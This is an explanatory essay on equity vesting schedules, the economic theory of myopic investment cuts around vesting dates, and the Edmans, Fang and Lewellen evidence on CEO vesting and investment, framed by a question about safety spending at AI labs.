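# Equity Vesting, Cuts to Long-Term Investment, and Safety Spending at AI Labs

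## How equity pay vests and why the date might matter

Equity vests when an employee or executive earns a permanent right to shares in the employer. Companies that pay partly in equity typically grant it on one date and let it vest over several years, usually on condition that the holder stays. Finance researchers study the vesting date because people tend to sell around it. A chief executive who is about to sell has a reason to care more about this quarter's share price than about the price in ten years.

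Managers can raise the share price now by spending less on projects that pay off late. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2016), in *Equity Vesting and Investment*, found that investment at US listed companies grew more slowly in quarters when more of the chief executive's equity vested. Economists call it myopia when managers give up long-run value to raise the share price or meet a target now, but they dispute whether this slower growth is an example. The same question arises at AI labs because they also pay in equity and have spending that is easy to put off. Safety spending here means the money, staff and computing that a lab devotes to preventing harm from its models, plus the revenue it forgoes through testing or delay. The lab bears these costs today, and the benefit may never appear in its accounts. No study has yet measured whether vesting affects safety spending.

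### Shares, options and units

The IRS's *Equity (Stock)-Based Compensation Audit Technique Guide* (2024), written for US tax examiners, covers the three forms of equity pay that matter here. Restricted stock consists of actual shares that the holder receives at the start but forfeits if they fail to meet a condition, usually staying at the company for a set time. A stock option is a right to buy a share at a fixed exercise price. An option with a $20 exercise price brings a gain of $30 if exercised when the share trades at $50, but it is not worth exercising when the share trades at $15. A restricted stock unit (RSU) is a promise to deliver a share (typically one per unit), or its value in cash, at a later date. The holder of a unit owns no stock until the company delivers it.

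Strictly speaking, as Edmans and colleagues note, options do not vest but "become exercisable". They use "vest" for both, and the shorthand is convenient.

Shares and options respond differently to a change in the share price, so researchers convert options into equivalent shares before adding the two together. They do this with an option's delta, which is how much its value changes when the share price changes by $1. An option with a delta of 0.6 counts as 0.6 of a share. If 20,000 such options vest for a chief executive in one quarter, they count as 12,000 shares. If 10,000 shares also vest that quarter and the share price is $50, the executive's vesting equity is 22,000 times $50, or $1.1 million.

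### One grant, followed through four years

A vesting schedule sets out when each part of a grant vests and on what condition. Time-based vesting requires continued service, and performance-based vesting also requires the company or its share price to reach a target. Under a graded schedule, the grant vests in instalments. A cliff is an initial period in which nothing vests, after which the whole grant or its first part vests at once.

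Under a four-year schedule with a one-year cliff, the first quarter of a 4,800-unit grant, 1,200 units, would vest at once at month 12. The remaining 3,600 would vest at 300 a quarter over the next twelve quarters. An employee who resigned in month 11 instead of month 13 would therefore lose 1,200 units and leave with none of the grant. The table compares this schedule with two others for a grant of the same size.

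| Months after grant | One-year cliff, then quarterly | Equal yearly instalments | Four-year cliff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 6, 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 0 |
| 15, 18, 21 | 300 each | 0 | 0 |
| 24 | 300 | 1,200 | 0 |
| 27, 30, 33 | 300 each | 0 | 0 |
| 36 | 300 | 1,200 | 0 |
| 39, 42, 45 | 300 each | 0 | 0 |
| 48 | 300 | 1,200 | 4,800 |

All three grants are worth the same if the holder stays for four years, but they give the holder the most reason to care about the share price at very different times. Technology start-ups have for decades used the one-year cliff to retain employees, according to *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* (Walker, 2025), a note for the equity-management company Carta.

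Employers also make refresh grants, which are additional grants to existing staff, each with its own vesting schedule. If the holder in the example receives 1,600 more units at month 24, vesting quarterly over four years with no cliff, another 100 units vest each quarter, raising the quarterly total from 300 to 400. Vesting then continues until month 72 instead of month 48.

### Why people sell when equity vests

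The simplest reason to sell vested equity is diversification. An employee's salary and the value of any unvested equity already depend on the company, so a cautious employee will want to sell some of what has vested.

Taxes can also give holders a reason to sell shares when they vest. The holder of a restricted stock unit generally owes income tax when the unit vests, even if they have received no cash. If 1,200 units vest at $50 a share, the holder has $60,000 of taxable income and, at an illustrative tax rate of 40%, owes $24,000, the value of 480 of the shares. Recipients of restricted stock can elect to pay tax when the stock is transferred to them instead, provided the IRS receives the election within 30 days, but Edmans and colleagues describe that choice as uncommon. The kind of options that executives generally receive are taxed on exercise, so vesting alone creates no tax bill.

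Senior executives have further reasons to sell when equity vests. Many companies require them to hold stock worth some multiple of their salary, and typically only vested equity counts. A chief executive at the minimum cannot sell until more vests. Others keep vested stock to maintain their voting power or to signal confidence in the company, and newly vested shares let them sell some without dropping below the level they want to hold.

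Chief executives tend to sell more stock when more of their equity vests. In the sample that Edmans and colleagues studied, a one-standard-deviation rise in vesting equity was associated with $140,000 more in stock sales by the chief executive in the same quarter, or 16% of the average level. This is far from every executive selling everything on the vesting date, but a dependable tendency to sell is enough for the argument.

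### When vesting and selling come apart

Holders of listed shares can usually sell soon after vesting, although companies often restrict insiders to certain trading windows. Shares in a private company may have no buyer, so the sale date, when the holder can first turn vested equity into cash, may come years after the vesting date. This gap matters for AI labs because some made many of their grants while private. Anthropic did not price its initial public offering (IPO) until 18 November 2026, with trading expected to begin the next day (Anthropic, 2026).

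Ordinary time-based units work badly in that setting. *What Are Double-Vest RSUs* (2023), an explainer from the law firm Goodwin, notes that holders would owe tax on the value of shares they have no market to sell. Private companies therefore tend to issue units with two conditions, which the law firm Cooley (2025) calls "two-tier" units. The holder must complete the required service, and the company must list its shares or change hands before the units expire. The units don't vest, and no tax is due, until both conditions are met.

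The second condition can make units that would have vested gradually vest all at once. Suppose the 4,800 units in the example also require a listing, and the listing condition is met at month 30. By then the holder has met the service condition for 3,000 units (the first 1,200 plus six quarters of 300), and all 3,000 vest together. The date depends on the company's plans and the state of the market, and everyone hired on similar terms has a block of units vest that day.

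Dropbox described terms like these in the prospectus for its 2018 listing. Its units typically had a four-year service period with a one-year cliff. If the company listed, the second condition was due to be met six months after the offering or on 15 March of the following year, whichever came first. The board then brought vesting forward to the date the offering's registration statement took effect for units whose holders had met the service condition by the end of 2017. Because boards can move vesting dates, researchers have to check them rather than assume they are fixed.

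Even after a company lists, a lock-up agreement may bar insiders, including employees, from selling their shares for a set time. Most lock-ups run for 180 days, according to the US markets regulator's investor guide *Initial Public Offerings Lockup Agreements*, and the company must disclose the terms in its prospectus. The guide also warns that the share price may fall as the end of the lock-up approaches, because investors expect heavy selling. Cooley's *Early Lock-Up Releases* (2025) gives the usual justification, which is that early selling by insiders could flood the market with shares and suggest that they lack confidence in the company. The 180-day convention has been loosening. *Locked Out* (2026), from Cohen Milstein, a law firm that acts for investors, treats the rocket company SpaceX's listing in June 2026 as a departure from it.

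Shareholders at a private company may be able to sell before it goes public. In a tender offer, the company or a group of investors offers to buy shares from existing holders, usually at a set price and up to a set amount. The timing of the offer doesn't depend on any individual's vesting schedule. If the prospect of selling drives myopia, then the date of the tender offer matters more at a private company than the vesting date, and vesting matters mainly because it determines how many shares each person can sell.

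### What a research cut does to reported earnings

A manager who wants to raise the share price soon can do so by cutting research spending, because of how US companies must account for it. Under a rule that dates from 1974, a company must record research and development (R&D) costs as expenses when it incurs them, as KPMG's *Research and development* (2025) explains. It cannot spread a researcher's salary over the years in which the work might earn money.

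A company that spends $5 million less on research staff this quarter reports $5 million more in pre-tax earnings this quarter, ignoring severance. Any loss comes several years later, when a product fails to appear. Edmans and colleagues add that because research generates cash so late, even forward-looking investors find it hard to value immediately. The share price may therefore not fall as much as the cut warrants.

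Companies account for equipment differently. If a company buys computers that it could also use on other projects, it records them as an asset and charges their cost gradually, as depreciation. Cancelling a $16 million purchase of machines with a four-year life saves $16 million in cash but raises earnings by only about $1 million a quarter, plus any interest saved. A manager who wants to raise this quarter's earnings can therefore do much more by cutting staff work than by cancelling equipment purchases of the same value.

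Interpreting R&D spending in published accounts requires knowing what the accounting definition covers. It includes designing, building and testing prototypes before production, but excludes routine quality testing during commercial production. Separate rules cover certain kinds of software development, and some of these rules let companies treat costs as an asset.

Higher earnings help an executive who is selling shares only if investors hear about them before the sale. A company announces a quarter's earnings after the quarter has ended, and by then the executive may already have sold. Until the announcement, investors can use two kinds of forecast. Analysts at banks and research firms publish estimates of what a company will earn, and investors later compare the announced figure with the consensus, which is roughly the average of those estimates. Companies also publish their own forecasts,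 called earnings guidance. Before the official announcement, an executive who has cut spending can tell investors through guidance, a press release or an interview, and analysts can raise their estimates. Guidance also tends to come just before a window in which insiders may trade.

### Why researchers use vesting dates

A finding that companies spend less on research when their chief executives hold more equity would be little evidence that equity causes the lower spending, because boards and managers both respond to the company's prospects. A board that sees a slump coming may redesign the pay package, while managers sensibly shelve projects. Pay and investment would then move together even if neither affected the other.

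Executives feel pressure to raise the stock price now because of the shares they expect to sell soon. Stock they must keep for ten years is a reason to protect the company's long-run value. Total holdings are also the wrong thing to measure, because they combine both kinds of stock.

Using actual sales instead brings back the first problem, because an executive who privately knows that the outlook is poor may sell stock and cut investment for that one reason. Some sales also meet sudden needs for cash that nobody could have foreseen when setting the quarter's budget. In *Equity Vesting and Managerial Myopia*, an account of an early draft of their research, Edmans, Fang and Lewellen describe their ideal experiment, which would force a chief executive to sell some equity for reasons unrelated to the company, with enough warning for the coming sale to affect the executive's decisions.

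Scheduled vesting is largely independent of a company's current investment opportunities. If a chief executive received a 4,800-unit grant in January 2023, the board scheduled the 300 units that vest in July 2026 three and a half years in advance, before anyone could know much about the company's investment opportunities that summer. The executive also knows the date in advance and can plan for it. Edmans and colleagues cite earlier work showing that most equity grants take three to five years to vest in full, which leaves a long gap between the board's decision and the quarter researchers want to study.

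The gap does not remove every difficulty. When vesting depends on an earnings target, cause and effect can be reversed, because a cut in research may raise earnings and so trigger the vesting. The dollar value of a vesting block also moves with the share price, even when the number of units does not. Good prospects raise both the share price and investment, so they should make vesting and investment rise together, which makes cuts harder to detect. Finally, most companies that grant restricted stock repeatedly do so in the same month, so their vesting dates recur at the same point each year. A regular seasonal dip in spending could then be mistaken for an effect of vesting unless the researcher adjusts for the time of year.

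The remaining possibility is that boards deliberately schedule equity to vest when they expect few good projects, perhaps because they already believe that vesting makes executives short-sighted. To produce the pattern this way, they would have to forecast, several years ahead, the quarter in which opportunities would shrink.

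## Models of why a manager about to sell cuts investment

Managers who want a high share price have no obvious reason to cut good projects. If investors can see what a project will earn, the share price rises when the company commits to it. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons*, by Froot, Perold and Stein, explains that in such a market even very short-term shareholders gain from long-term investment, because they can sell at the higher price before the project pays off. The economist Michael Jensen argued in 1986 that myopia arises when managers own too little stock or misunderstand what moves its price.

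Two papers by Jeremy Stein reach the opposite conclusion. *Takeover Threats and Managerial Myopia* (1988) considers managers who fear a takeover. Shareholders are imperfectly informed, so a temporary dip in earnings may lead them to undervalue the stock, which makes a takeover at too low a price more likely. Managers therefore raise current profits at the expense of the company's long-term interests. How far they go depends partly on how much they want to keep control and how much inside information the bidders have.

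### Why cutting persists when investors expect it

The second paper, *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein 1989), shows that the problem can arise even if investors are fully rational and know as much about the company's prospects as managers do. In the model, earnings have a lasting part and a temporary part, and nobody can observe the two separately. When earnings rise, investors treat some of the rise as lasting and increase their forecasts for every future year.

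The manager can add to this year's earnings by "borrowing" from next year's, for instance by skipping a worthwhile project. Investors cannot see how much the manager has borrowed, because some investments are not reported separately. For example, a company records what it spends on looking after clients among its operating expenses, and if it holds prices down to win customers, it just reports a lower profit. The company loses more than it gains from this borrowing, and each further dollar borrowed does more damage, because the manager gives up the least valuable projects first and then has to sacrifice better ones.

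Investors expect a manager who is about to sell to raise current earnings by cutting investment. They estimate the increase and subtract it from reported earnings, so on average they pay the right price. But they subtract the same amount whether or not a particular manager has cut investment, so a manager who keeps investing reports lower earnings and sells at too low a price.

Suppose a company's shares are worth $100 each if it keeps a project and $95 if it drops the project. Dropping it raises reported earnings, which adds $8 to today's share price. The manager will sell half of their shares now and keep the rest.

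| | Investors expect no cut | Investors expect a cut |
|---|---|---|
| Price today if the manager invests | $100 | $87 |
| Price today if the manager cuts | $108 | $95 |
| Manager's average per share if they invest | $100 | $93.50 |
| Manager's average per share if they cut | $101.50 | $95 |

In both columns, the manager does better by cutting, so investors expect a cut and pay $95, which is what the shares are worth. The manager would be better off if both sides could settle on investment and a price of $100, but investors cannot check a promise to invest. Stein compares the outcome to the prisoner's dilemma, in which people who each make their own best choice reach a result they would all like to avoid.

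### How much a manager has to sell

The manager profits from the cut only if they are about to sell a large enough fraction of their stock. If they sell a fraction *w*, then for each share they hold, the cut gains them $8*w* through the higher price and loses them $5(1 − *w*) through the lower value of the stock they keep. The gain exceeds the loss when *w* is more than 5/13, or about 38%. A manager with 100,000 shares who plans to sell 30,000 would gain $240,000 and lose $350,000, and so would keep the project. If they planned to sell 50,000, they would gain $400,000 and lose $250,000, and so would cut it.

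A manager profits from a hidden cut when the price gain divided by the long-run loss exceeds (1 − *w*)/*w*. A manager selling half their shares will therefore make any hidden cut whose price gain exceeds the long-run loss. A manager selling a tenth will do so only if the price gain is more than nine times the loss. This rule considers only the manager's shares, and pride in the work or fear for one's reputation would raise the threshold.

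This is why Edmans and colleagues look at the equity an executive is likely to sell soon rather than total holdings. An executive with $100 million of stock who will soon sell $1 million has less reason to raise this quarter's stock price than one with $10 million who will soon sell $5 million.

In Stein's full model the manager also chooses how much to cut. Let *r* be the return that shareholders require and *a* the fraction of an earnings surprise that investors treat as lasting. An extra $1 of earnings raises the share price by *a*/*r*, because investors add *a* dollars to every future year. Skipping a $1 project therefore gives the manager the $1 itself, which the company pays out as a dividend, plus *wa*/*r* from the higher sale price. The cost is the manager's remaining share of what the project would have returned. If *h* is the return at which the manager is indifferent between investing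 and cutting, then

1 + *h* = [(1 + *r*) / (1 − *w*)] × [1 + *wa*/*r*]

A manager who sells nothing sets *h* equal to *r* and invests correctly. If *r* is 10% and *a* is one half, a manager who sells 2% of the holding each year rejects hidden projects that return less than 23%, and one who sells 10% rejects those that return less than 83%. The 83% figure is extreme because, in the model, the manager cares only about money from shares and investors expect half of every surprise to last indefinitely.

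The value of *a* depends on how informative current earnings are. Stein gives it as √(*k* + *k*²/4) − *k*/2, where *k* is the variance of lasting shocks to earnings divided by the variance of temporary ones. It equals one half when *k* is one half, and it approaches zero when most changes in earnings are temporary. Investors in a start-up whose main product does not yet exist learn little from this year's earnings, so its managers have less to gain by inflating them. A money manager told Stein that analysts of high-tech start-ups joke that they don't worry about current earnings until they turn positive. In the example above, reducing *a* from 0.5 to 0.05 lowers the threshold from 83% to 28%.

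The model also suggests a different reading of some evidence that seems to rule out myopia. A 1985 study by McConnell and Muscarella found that share prices outside the oil industry rose when companies announced more investment. Jensen took this as a sign that managers who care about the share price do not hold back investment. Stein replies that if managers reject every project below a very high return, the ones they announce must be unusually good, so investors should welcome them.

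A manager about to sell is least likely to cut spending that investors can easily identify, such as a new factory. The prediction is less clear for research spending. Companies report it separately, so investors can see the total, but they cannot tell from it whether a cut removed a promising project or a hopeless one.

Stein offers Analog Devices, a semiconductor maker, as a suggestive example of how accounting can affect investment. In 1980 the company set up a subsidiary to finance small technology firms, whose losses generally did not appear in Analog's income statement. A 1985 change in accounting standards forced Analog to include them. Its new investments through the subsidiary fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, then rose to $6.1 million in 1987. But its own research budget kept growing as a share of sales, even though research also reduces reported earnings. So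 the case is better evidence that accounting influences where a company does its research than that it reduces total research.

### Why equity held for longer restrains the manager

A manager who has to keep company stock loses more money from a harmful cut. *Dynamic CEO Compensation* (Edmans, Gabaix and colleagues, 2012) derives a pay contract that would remove the temptation to make such cuts altogether. The contract puts the chief executive's expected pay into an account of cash and company stock, from which the executive can withdraw only part each year.

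If a manager can hide the damage from a cut for up to three years, the account does not vest fully until three years after the manager leaves. Otherwise the manager could inflate results in the final year and take the money before the damage appeared. The company can still sell some of the stock in the account after the price rises, which reduces the manager's risk, but the proceeds stay in the account in case the gains later reverse.

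Deterring an impatient executive from manipulating returns takes incentives that grow stronger over time. Suppose a manipulation adds 0.9 to returns this year for every 1 it takes away next year. An executive who values next year's money at 95% of this year's has no reason to do it, but one who values it at 80% does. In the simplest version of the model, the link between the second executive's pay and returns must strengthen by 12.5% a year (0.9 divided by 0.8) for the later loss to offset the immediate gain. This contract also costs more, because the executive wants higher pay for bearing more risk.

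Edmans, Gabaix and colleagues allow for cuts that do harm only in certain circumstances. One of their examples is factory safety, where investment pays off only if there is a disaster. An executive who cuts safety spending and sells before any disaster bears none of the loss, so in their model part of the executive's pay must still depend on later returns.

Contracts like this remove all manipulation. In *CEO Horizon, Optimal Pay Duration, and the Escalation of Short-Termism*, Marinovic and Varas consider the approach most useful where manipulation would be very costly to the firm or is easy to prevent. It is less useful for understanding companies where manipulation does occur.

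### How the threat of dismissal can reverse the effect

Edmans, Gabaix and colleagues assume that the executive stays for a fixed period and leave dismissals to later research. Laux (2011), in *Stock Option Vesting Conditions, CEO Turnover, and Myopic Investment*, studies an executive whom the board may dismiss and finds that long vesting can then worsen myopia.

In this model, a board hires a chief executive without knowing whether the executive will suit the job. The executive divides a fixed budget between a short-term project and a more productive long-term one, and the board can't see the split. If early results are poor, the board concludes that the executive is probably a bad fit and hires someone else. The executive's options all vest at the end of the long-term project, so an executive dismissed before then loses them.

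The options therefore pay only if good early results save the executive's job and good later results make the options valuable. Suppose that, under a well-suited executive, the chance of success in each period is 20% if the matching project gets no money and 60% if it gets the whole budget. Putting everything into the long-term project gives a 20% chance of keeping the job and a 60% chance of later success, or 12% for both. Splitting the budget equally gives 40% for each, or 16% for both, so the executive will choose the equal split.

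Shareholders would instead want about 90% to go to the long-term project, according to Laux's formula, if early success is worth $100 million, later success is worth $120 million, half of new hires suit the job, and a replacement costs $1 million. The other 10% would go to the short-term project because early results help the board spot a bad hire. Laux compares this to a university department that encourages a new assistant professor to do some smaller, quicker research before the department decides whether to keep them.

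Laux proposes letting some options vest early but preventing the executive from exercising them until the long-term results are known. An executive who is dismissed then keeps a stake in the long-term project. In the example, the executive puts 78% of the budget into that project if 20% of the options vest early, and 90%, the share shareholders prefer, if 27% vest early. Cash severance would also reduce the executive's loss from dismissal, but it would give the executive no reason to care about later results.

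The board stops short of 27%, however, because early vesting also weakens the incentive to work. An executive who makes no effort still keeps the vested options and profits if the successor does well. The best contract in the model therefore leaves some myopia in place. Laux warns that rules requiring minimum vesting periods could backfire for the same reason that long vesting does.

It is realistic to assume that executives lose unvested equity when they leave. Laux cites a study by Yermack of 179 departures, which found that executives generally forfeited it unless they had reached a minimum retirement age. But the argument applies mainly to executives whose position is uncertain, such as recent hires. If the board does not intend to replace the chief executive, long vesting encourages long-term investment in the usual way.

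Laux's executive is trying to impress the board, whereas Stein's manager is trying to impress the stock market, so short-termism should appear at different times in the two models. Stein's manager has the strongest reason to cut investment just before a sale. Laux's executive has the strongest reason while much of their equity is unvested and they could realistically be dismissed, so a vesting cliff could encourage cuts well before the day it ends.

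### When a shorter horizon serves the owners

A manager who invests little in the long term may be acting in the owners' interests. In Thakor's (2021) model in *Short-termism, Managerial Talent, and Firm Value*, managers prefer long projects because they earn more from them, and some firms insist on short projects to limit managers' pay.

The firm wants a manager to search hard for a good project and to propose nothing if the search fails. It can judge a short project by its result, but it must judge a long one by an early signal that may be wrong. It therefore needs to offer a larger bonus for a good signal to make the same effort worthwhile. The larger bonus tempts the manager to propose a bad project and hope for a good signal anyway, so the firm must also pay more to a manager who proposes nothing.

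Suppose a manager values the effort of searching at $100,000, the search succeeds 80% of the time, and a bad project has an even chance of paying off. Leaving out discounting, Thakor's formulas for a single short project give a payment of $250,000 if the project succeeds and $125,000 if the manager proposes nothing. For a long project whose early signal is right 75% of the time, the payments double to $500,000 and $250,000. The firm then pays a talented manager $125,000 more on average with the long project, so it should choose the short one unless the long one adds at least that much expected value.

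The extra value of long projects grows with firm size, but the pay needed to motivate the manager does not. Thakor therefore predicts that the smallest firms will choose short projects and the largest will choose long ones. The short project is still worth less in total, and is better for the firm's owners only because they cannot directly observe the manager's effort or the project's quality.

Debt can also give shareholders a reason to prefer quick results. Hackbarth, Rivera and Wong (2022) point out in *Optimal Short-Termism* that shareholders receive all of the gain from higher profits today but may have to share the gain from growth with bondholders, who take over the company's assets if it defaults. Suppose a company can spend $10 million on a project that will return $12 million, but the company has a 20% chance of defaulting first, in which case bondholders will take everything. Shareholders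 expect to receive $9.6 million from the project, so they would rather have the $10 million now, even though the project is worth more than it costs.

This reason for short-termism gets stronger as default gets closer. When Hackbarth and colleagues put realistic numbers into their model, they found that the distortions caused by debt reduced the firm's total value by about 1%, and excessive short-termism accounted for up to half of that loss. They also modeled impatient shareholders taking control. Raising the return those shareholders demand by one percentage point lowered the value of the shares by about 1% and of the debt by about 5%.

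In practice, creditors don't always seem to want managers to have a longer horizon. Akins, Bitting and colleagues (2017), in *CEO Short-Term Incentives and the Agency Cost of Debt*, found that companies gave their chief executives shorter-term incentives after breaching the terms of a loan. The researchers interpret this as a sign that creditors' interests influence executive pay. The finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that short-termism mainly benefits shareholders at creditors' expense.

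An investment choice that suits one firm may also harm others. Milbradt and Oehmke (2014) study firms that switch to shorter projects because long ones are expensive to finance. The switch worsens the financing terms for firms that already had short projects, and these firms change their investments in turn. Together, firms can end up investing for too short a term even though each is making the best choice for itself.

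A firm's size, its debts and the difficulty of judging long projects change slowly, so they don't explain why spending would fall in the particular quarter when an executive's equity vests. The efficiency hypothesis holds that investment cuts around vesting remove waste and so do not harm the firm. This requires that the manager normally invests too much. Jensen had this kind of manager in mind when he argued that stock market pressure disciplines executives.

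Suppose a manager with 100,000 shares runs a wasteful project that costs shareholders $2 a share in the long run but gives the manager prestige they value at $300,000. In an ordinary quarter, ending the project would add $200,000 to the value of the manager's shares, which is less than the prestige is worth. Now suppose the manager is selling half of the shares this quarter, and ending the project would raise reported earnings enough to add $8 to the share price. Ending it would bring the manager $400,000 on the shares sold and $100,000 on the rest, so the manager ends the project, and shareholders benefit.

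Spending would fall at the same time as in a myopic cut, so researchers cannot tell the two explanations apart by timing alone. Stein raises the same problem about leveraged buyouts, in which investors buy a company largely with borrowed money. A 1988 study by Kaplan found that these companies tended to reduce costs and investment afterwards. They may have cut waste, valuable projects or both. Researchers who study vesting also face this problem and have to rely on indirect tests.

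### The conditions for harmful cuts

An approaching sale of shares usually causes harmful cuts only if investors cannot see what the company is giving up. If they could, the share price would fall by the full long-run cost and the manager would gain nothing. Stein notes some exceptions. Managers who know more than investors may openly make a costly move, such as borrowing to buy back shares, to show that the company is strong. If uninformed traders push prices away from the company's real value, a manager with a short horizon may also avoid long-term projects even when everyone can see them.

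The manager must also sell before investors can see the damage from the cut. Stein's argument applies equally if a takeover may force the manager to give up shares at today's price, or if the company needs to raise money by issuing new shares. Vesting does not create pressure to cut investment if the manager cannot sell until the results of the cut are known, because the sale price will then reflect the damage. In Laux's model, by contrast, the manager worries about forfeiting the equity and need not plan to sell at all.

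Finally, the person with equity to sell must have some control over the spending. An engineer with many shares to sell may benefit from a cut in research but have no say in the budget, while a department head who sets the budget may have very little equity to sell.

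## Investment in quarters when a CEO's equity vests

The most direct evidence that companies invest less when a chief executive's equity vests comes from Edmans and colleagues, who followed 2,043 US listed firms. When vesting equity was one standard deviation higher (about $2.3 million), investment growth in the same quarter was lower by an annualised 0.2% of the firm's assets, or about $1.8 million a year at the median firm, which had assets of $856 million. The estimate held under most of the researchers' changes to the method. It is much less clear whether the forgone investment would have been worth making.

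### Reconstructing when equity vested

Since 2006, US companies have had to list each stock and option grant that their top executives hold and report whether it has vested. Equilar, a company that collects pay data, compiles these disclosures for firms in the Russell 3000, an index of large and small US companies. Edmans and colleagues bought the records for 2006 to 2010. The records give the number of shares that vested each year, but not the number of options, and they don't show the quarter in which either vested.

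The researchers calculated how many options vested each year for each combination of exercise price and expiry date. They took the options that were unvested at the start of the year, added any new grants, and subtracted those still unvested at the end. Options usually vest on an anniversary of the grant and expire on one too, so the researchers used the expiry date to work out the quarter in which they vested.

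Shares have no expiry date, and Equilar has no grant dates for shares awarded before 2006. For those older grants, the researchers assumed that each firm granted shares at the same times of year as it did later. This guess is reasonable because 83% of the firms that granted restricted stock more than once after 2006 did so in the same month.

The paper uses James McCann, chief executive of the online florist 1-800-Flowers.com, as an example. In June 2008 McCann had 20,000 unvested options that would expire in December 2014. A year later 10,000 were left and the company had added none, so 10,000 must have vested, and the expiry date implies that they vested in the last quarter of 2008. Another 10,000 options from a different grant vested in the same quarter. Adjusted for their deltas, the 20,000 options that vested were equivalent to 16,345 shares, worth about $98,400 at the $6.02 share price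 when the quarter began.

McCann also had 67,434 shares vest during the year. The company's later grants fell in October and May, so the researchers assigned half of the shares to each of the quarters containing those months. That gave McCann vesting equity of $301,376 in the last quarter of 2008 and $69,794 in the second quarter of 2009, when the share price was far lower. Vesting equity was zero in the other two quarters.

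The researchers left out financial firms and utilities. They also needed a year of earlier records for each calculation, so the sample covers fiscal years 2007 to 2010. It contains 26,724 observations, each for one chief executive at one firm in one quarter. Vesting equity averaged $785,000, but nothing vested in 62% of the quarters. Options made up about three times as much of the average as shares did.

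### Comparing each firm with itself

The main test is a regression, which estimates how much investment growth differs when vesting equity differs and other measured factors stay the same:

change in investment = *β* × vesting equity + controls + firm, year and quarter effects + error

The change in investment is from the previous quarter to the current one, as a share of the firm's total assets. A negative *β* means that investment grows more slowly when more equity vests. The controls include the CEO's salary, bonus, age, tenure and other equity, and the firm's size, cash, debt, profitability and recent stock returns. They also include Tobin's Q, roughly the ratio of a firm's market value to its assets, which economists use as a sign of good investment opportunities.

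The firm effects, usually called fixed effects, subtract each firm's own average, which removes average differences between firms, such as a drug company investing more than a supermarket chain. The regression then tests whether a firm's investment grows more slowly than usual in quarters when an unusually large amount of its chief executive's equity vests. The year effects absorb shocks that hit all firms, which matters because the sample includes the financial crisis, and the quarter effects absorb seasonal patterns that firms share.

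Edmans and colleagues ran the regression on R&D, capital expenditure, net investment, and R&D combined with each of the other two. Capital expenditure is the cash a firm spends on buildings and equipment. Net investment is the change in the balance-sheet value of those assets, after depreciation. The table shows the fall in each measure associated with a one-standard-deviation rise in vesting equity, calculated from the paper's estimates.

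| Measure | Annualised fall, as a share of assets | Annualised fall at the median firm |
|---|---|---|
| R&D | 0.06% | $0.5 million |
| Capital expenditure | 0.08% | $0.7 million |
| Net investment | 0.14% | $1.2 million |
| R&D plus capital expenditure | 0.15% | $1.3 million |
| R&D plus net investment | 0.21% | $1.8 million |

All five estimates are statistically significant. For four of them, chance alone would produce an estimate this large less than 1% of the time, and for net investment less than 5% of the time. The headline figure of $1.8 million is mostly buildings and equipment, and about 25% research. It is an annual rate, so the fall in the quarter itself is about $450,000.

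The paper puts the fall at 11% of the average ratio of investment to assets, but that figure seems to come from dividing an annualised fall by a quarterly average. It implies an average ratio of about 1.9%, which looks low for an annual ratio, since annual data in a 2014 draft by Edmans and colleagues imply that research alone averaged about 5.5% of assets a year. If 1.9% is a quarterly ratio, the fall is closer to 3% of a typical quarter's investment.

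Edmans and colleagues also found the effect in a 2013 draft based on whole years, which avoids the guesswork about quarters. R&D growth was lower by 0.11% of assets, or about $1 million a year, when vesting equity rose from the 25th percentile to the 75th. The final paper also repeats the quarterly test without performance-based vesting, because a cut in spending could itself trigger that vesting. Investment still fell on all five measures.

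Some variations gave weaker results. When the researchers separated stock from options, options were significantly linked to four of the five measures and stock to only two. When they studied the level of investment instead of its growth, all five estimates were still negative, but only one was significant at the 5% level. The researchers suggest that firms find it easier to scale back planned hiring than to lay off staff or shut down a project. If they are right, firms typically respond to vesting by starting new work more slowly.

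### Whether planned sales explain the cuts

If vesting affects investment because chief executives are about to sell stock, they should cut investment more when they are expected to sell more. To test this, Edmans and colleagues estimated how much stock a chief executive would sell in a quarter, given how much vested. They then checked whether investment grew more slowly when the estimate was larger. Using estimated instead of actual sales filters out sales prompted by bad news or a sudden need for cash.

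Investment growth fell on all five measures as CEOs' predicted equity sales rose, but it had almost no relation to their actual equity sales. The researchers attribute this difference mainly to unplanned sales.

The link from vesting to selling is reliable but weak. A one-standard-deviation rise in vesting equity goes with $140,000 of extra sales, or only 6 cents for each extra dollar that vests. The two-step method still attributes the whole fall in investment to those extra sales, because it assumes that vesting affects investment only through them. That assumption may be wrong. Edmans and colleagues cite research showing that chief executives are more likely to leave when their equity vests, and one who is about to leave may hold off on new projects. The regressions adjust for the arrival of a new chief executive, but not for a current one's plans to leave.

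Companies also often grant equity to several executives on the same day, so the finance chief and the head of research may have equity vesting in the same quarter as the chief executive. The study measures only the chief executive's vesting equity.

### Why the effect is small

In this sample, an average of $785,000 of the CEO's equity vested in a quarter, and another $5,656,000 remained unvested. A CEO who sold everything that vested would sell about 12% of the total. If we ignore equity that had vested earlier, *w* is about 12%. The threshold (1 − *w*)/*w* then implies that a hidden cut would benefit the CEO only if the price gain was more than about 7.2 times the long-run loss, which is likely to be true of few cuts.

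Incentives are much stronger in some quarters than in the average quarter. Equity vests in only 38% of quarters, and the average amount vesting in those quarters is about $2.1 million. With the same amount unvested, the required ratio drops to 2.7.

Vested equity raises the ratio further if the executive intends to keep it. Chief executives in the sample held an average of $70.4 million of such equity, although the median was $13.3 million. An executive with the average holding who sold only the newly vested equity would need a price gain of about 97 times the loss. McCann held about $236 million of vested equity, so the ratio in the last quarter of 2008 would have been nearly 800. Selling $301,376 of stock would have given McCann almost no financial reason to harm the company. The theory applies much better to executives who own little vested stock or plan to sell much of it.

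The theory also suggests that executives with more unvested equity should cut investment less. The study found no significant relation between unvested equity and investment growth. This is not strong evidence against the theory, because some of the unvested equity may vest in the next quarter. In Laux's model, the fear of forfeiting unvested equity can also encourage short-termism.

### How the gain could reach the share price in time

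An executive who sells shares during the quarter needs investors to expect higher earnings before the official announcement. Edmans and colleagues found that analysts raised their forecasts slightly within the quarter when more equity vested. A one-standard-deviation rise in vesting equity was associated with a forecast increase of about 0.009% of the share price, or less than half a cent on a $50 share.

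Firms also issued positive earnings guidance slightly more often. The same rise in vesting equity was associated with 0.04 more positive announcements per quarter, although this result was significant only at the 10% level. Vesting had no significant relation to negative guidance, so these firms were not simply issuing more guidance of every kind.

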